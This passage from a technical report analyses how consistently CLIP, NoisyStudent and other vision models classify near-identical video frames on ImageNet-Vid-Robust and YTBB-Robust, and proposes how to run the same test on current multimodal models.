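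The choice of log-odds matters more. A straight line through the plain percentages of AlexNet and NASNet-Large predicts only 81.0% for CLIP, which would put CLIP 8 points above the trend. But a straight line can't be right near the top of the scale, because the drop has to shrink towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. The anchors are random frames, so a classifier that is almost never wrong on anchors is almost never wrong on their neighbours either. If it misclassifies one frame in 1,000, at most about 2% of groups of 20 neighbours can contain a mistake. Yet the straight line predicts 86% on the worst frames for a classifier that gets every anchor right. A line in log-odds does make the drop shrink to zero at the top, although that doesn't prove it fits at lower accuracies.

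Fine-tuned networks get close to CLIP's accuracy on YTBB-Robust, so the comparison there spans a smaller gap in accuracy. The fine-tuned ResNet-152's odds of being right fall from 13.1 on the anchors to 5.5 on the worst frames, which is 42% of the original odds. CLIP's odds fall from 19.8 to 7.7, or 39%. By this measure, CLIP is about as consistent as a much smaller network that trained on frames from the same collection. CLIP had no such training, which is a point in its favor, but the result doesn't suggest that web-scale pretraining adds a separate kind of stability.

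### NoisyStudent and the amount of data

Taori and colleagues' collection includes models trained on much more data than ImageNet. Of these, only NoisyStudent combines high accuracy with substantial effective robustness on the neighbour frames. Its effective robustness is 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 points on YTBB-Robust.

The amount of extra training data is unlikely to explain the difference. FixResNeXt learned from about three times as many extra images as the other model and is almost as accurate on the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, but it scores 9.9 points lower on the worst frames. Based on the rough linear fit between anchor and worst-frame accuracy, the difference in anchor accuracy explains about 3.5 of those points.

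Taori and colleagues suggest investigating self-training, in which a network learns from another network's labels. The noise could also explain NoisyStudent's result, because a student that has to reproduce its teacher's label on an altered picture is doing something close to stability training, on 300 million images. So could the network's size. The collection has no EfficientNet-L2 trained without the extra images, so NoisyStudent's relative robustness can't be calculated, and nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the network.

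The 7.4 points on YTBB-Robust probably overstate the effect. The three models in the table that choose among ImageNet's classes all score 68% or 69% on its anchors, compared with 86% to 89% on the other set, so the labels seem to impose a ceiling. If a model is near that ceiling, many of its remaining errors come from classes it can't name well, and its accuracy on the frames it can name is much higher than 68%. The trend, which uses overall accuracy, then predicts too large a drop. But FixResNeXt is at the same ceiling and still drops by 11.2 points, so the ceiling can't be the whole explanation.

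### Class names and averaged scores

The poor fit between ImageNet's classes and the videos' classes also affects how CLIP compares with other models. Zero-shot CLIP can use the label "person", but an ImageNet classifier has no such class. To score an ImageNet classifier on Youtube-BB, researchers count the answers "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as "person", which leaves most people in most videos without a suitable label.

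Most of CLIP's lead on the YTBB-Robust anchors seems to come from using the videos' own class names. Radford and colleagues report that training a final layer on ImageNet made no significant difference to accuracy on either video set. They must be comparing it with a zero-shot CLIP that also used ImageNet's classes, because the version with the videos' own class names scores 26.5 points higher on the YTBB-Robust anchors. Better class names therefore improved accuracy on these videos far more than training a final layer did.

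Switching CLIP from the ImageNet layer to the right class names did little for consistency on YTBB-Robust, where the drop from pm-0 to pm-10 is 5.6 points with the ImageNet layer and 6.7 with the right names. The paper's headline results don't show this because they average pm-0 and pm-10 for each video set and combine that average with scores on five other natural shifts. On YTBB-Robust, the average rises from 65.9% to 91.9% between the two versions of CLIP. Radford and colleagues write that zero-shot CLIP closes up to 75% of the robustness gap, but this is the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on other collections of pictures, not a measure of flicker between video frames.

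*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) uses the same average for smaller versions of CLIP and compares each with a standard classifier of the same architecture.

| Architecture | ImageNet-Vid-Robust: standard | CLIP | YTBB-Robust: standard | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.1% | 64.9% | 50.1% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 62.8% | 71.3% | 53.1% | 61.8% |
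| ViT-B/32 | 77.7% | 74.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.8% | 80.3% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

CLIP training helps the two convolutional networks and slightly hurts the two vision transformers. Wang and colleagues write that CLIP models beat the standard ones on every natural shift except a newer copy of the ImageNet test set, but their own figures for the transformers contradict this. These scores don't measure flicker, because an average of 80% could come from a model that goes from 82% to 78% or from one that goes from 88% to 72%.

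Wang and colleagues also suspect that CLIP saw some of the test pictures during training. Radford and colleagues had searched for such duplicates across 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points, but they couldn't check how many duplicates their search missed among the 400 million training images. Overlap would matter more on video than on unrelated pictures, because a model that had learned one frame of a clip would probably classify the whole group of similar frames correctly.

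### Fine-tuning CLIP

Training the final layer on ImageNet raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but slightly lowered its average accuracy under the natural shifts. Wortsman and colleagues proposed a way to keep more of both advantages, called WiSE-FT. It fine-tunes the model and then averages the new weights $\theta_1$ with the original zero-shot weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

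The mixing weight $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the fine-tuned one). The averaged model has the same size and speed as either. Higher accuracy on unfamiliar pictures wouldn't by itself show that averaging the weights reduces flicker.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

A search found no pm-10 scores for models from 2025 or 2026. CLIP's scores from 2021 are the most recent in this report for a web-scale model, and they are weak evidence of how often a current multimodal model changes its answer between near-identical frames. The evidence on newer models comes from related tests.

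The closest evidence to a video-frame test of current models is probably the earlier test of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on slightly shifted photographs. It measures worst-case performance across nearly identical images, but the shifts are synthetic, the task is question answering, and both models are now well behind the leading ones.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 much newer models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

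As with pm-10, much of that fall comes from requiring several correct answers at once. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. A model can therefore score in the eighties without being especially weak on variants.

The variants are quite unlike video frames. Faisal (2026), in the news article *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that they change the wording, the objects or the layout. A person would notice such changes, and some of the questions have no picture. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, which makes the exam harder than a random sample of easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.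 Current models therefore still make mistakes on simple pictures, but the exam doesn't measure how often a small camera movement causes one.

Two tests of models that take video as input are less directly relevant. *VMDT* (2025) compares 19 such models on eight ordinary frames and on eight adversarially altered ones, each set joined into an eight-second video. Accuracy fell by only 2.2% on average. But the attacks were designed against other models, which usually makes them weaker. Each model also receives all eight frames before it answers, so an error on one frame may not change the answer for the whole clip. The score is an average over videos, which makes it more comparable to Gu and colleagues' 3% than to a pm-10 drop.

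*INFACT* (2026) tests 14 video models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their accuracy on unaltered videos has a 0.978 correlation with their reliability on altered inputs. This is expected from the accuracy trend and is a reason to keep correcting for accuracy in newer models. However, the two rankings don't match perfectly, and some models with similar accuracy differ in reliability. Part of the reliability score also increases with sensitivity to the order of events, which is unrelated to giving similar frames the same label.

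Running the original test on a current model would be feasible, since the two sets contain about 61,000 images in total. It would need one extra control. An image classifier gives the same answer every time it sees the same frame, whereas a language model usually picks its words partly at random and can answer differently on an identical picture. If random choice alone made a model wrong on 0.3% of calls, the chance of at least one error over 20 neighbours would be

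$$1 - 0.997^{20} \approx 5.8\%$$

That is almost as large as CLIP's entire loss on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. A fair test would therefore also show the model the same anchor frame 20 times and count how many correct answers it loses. The frames have been public since 2019, so the testers would also have to consider whether the model had seen them in training.
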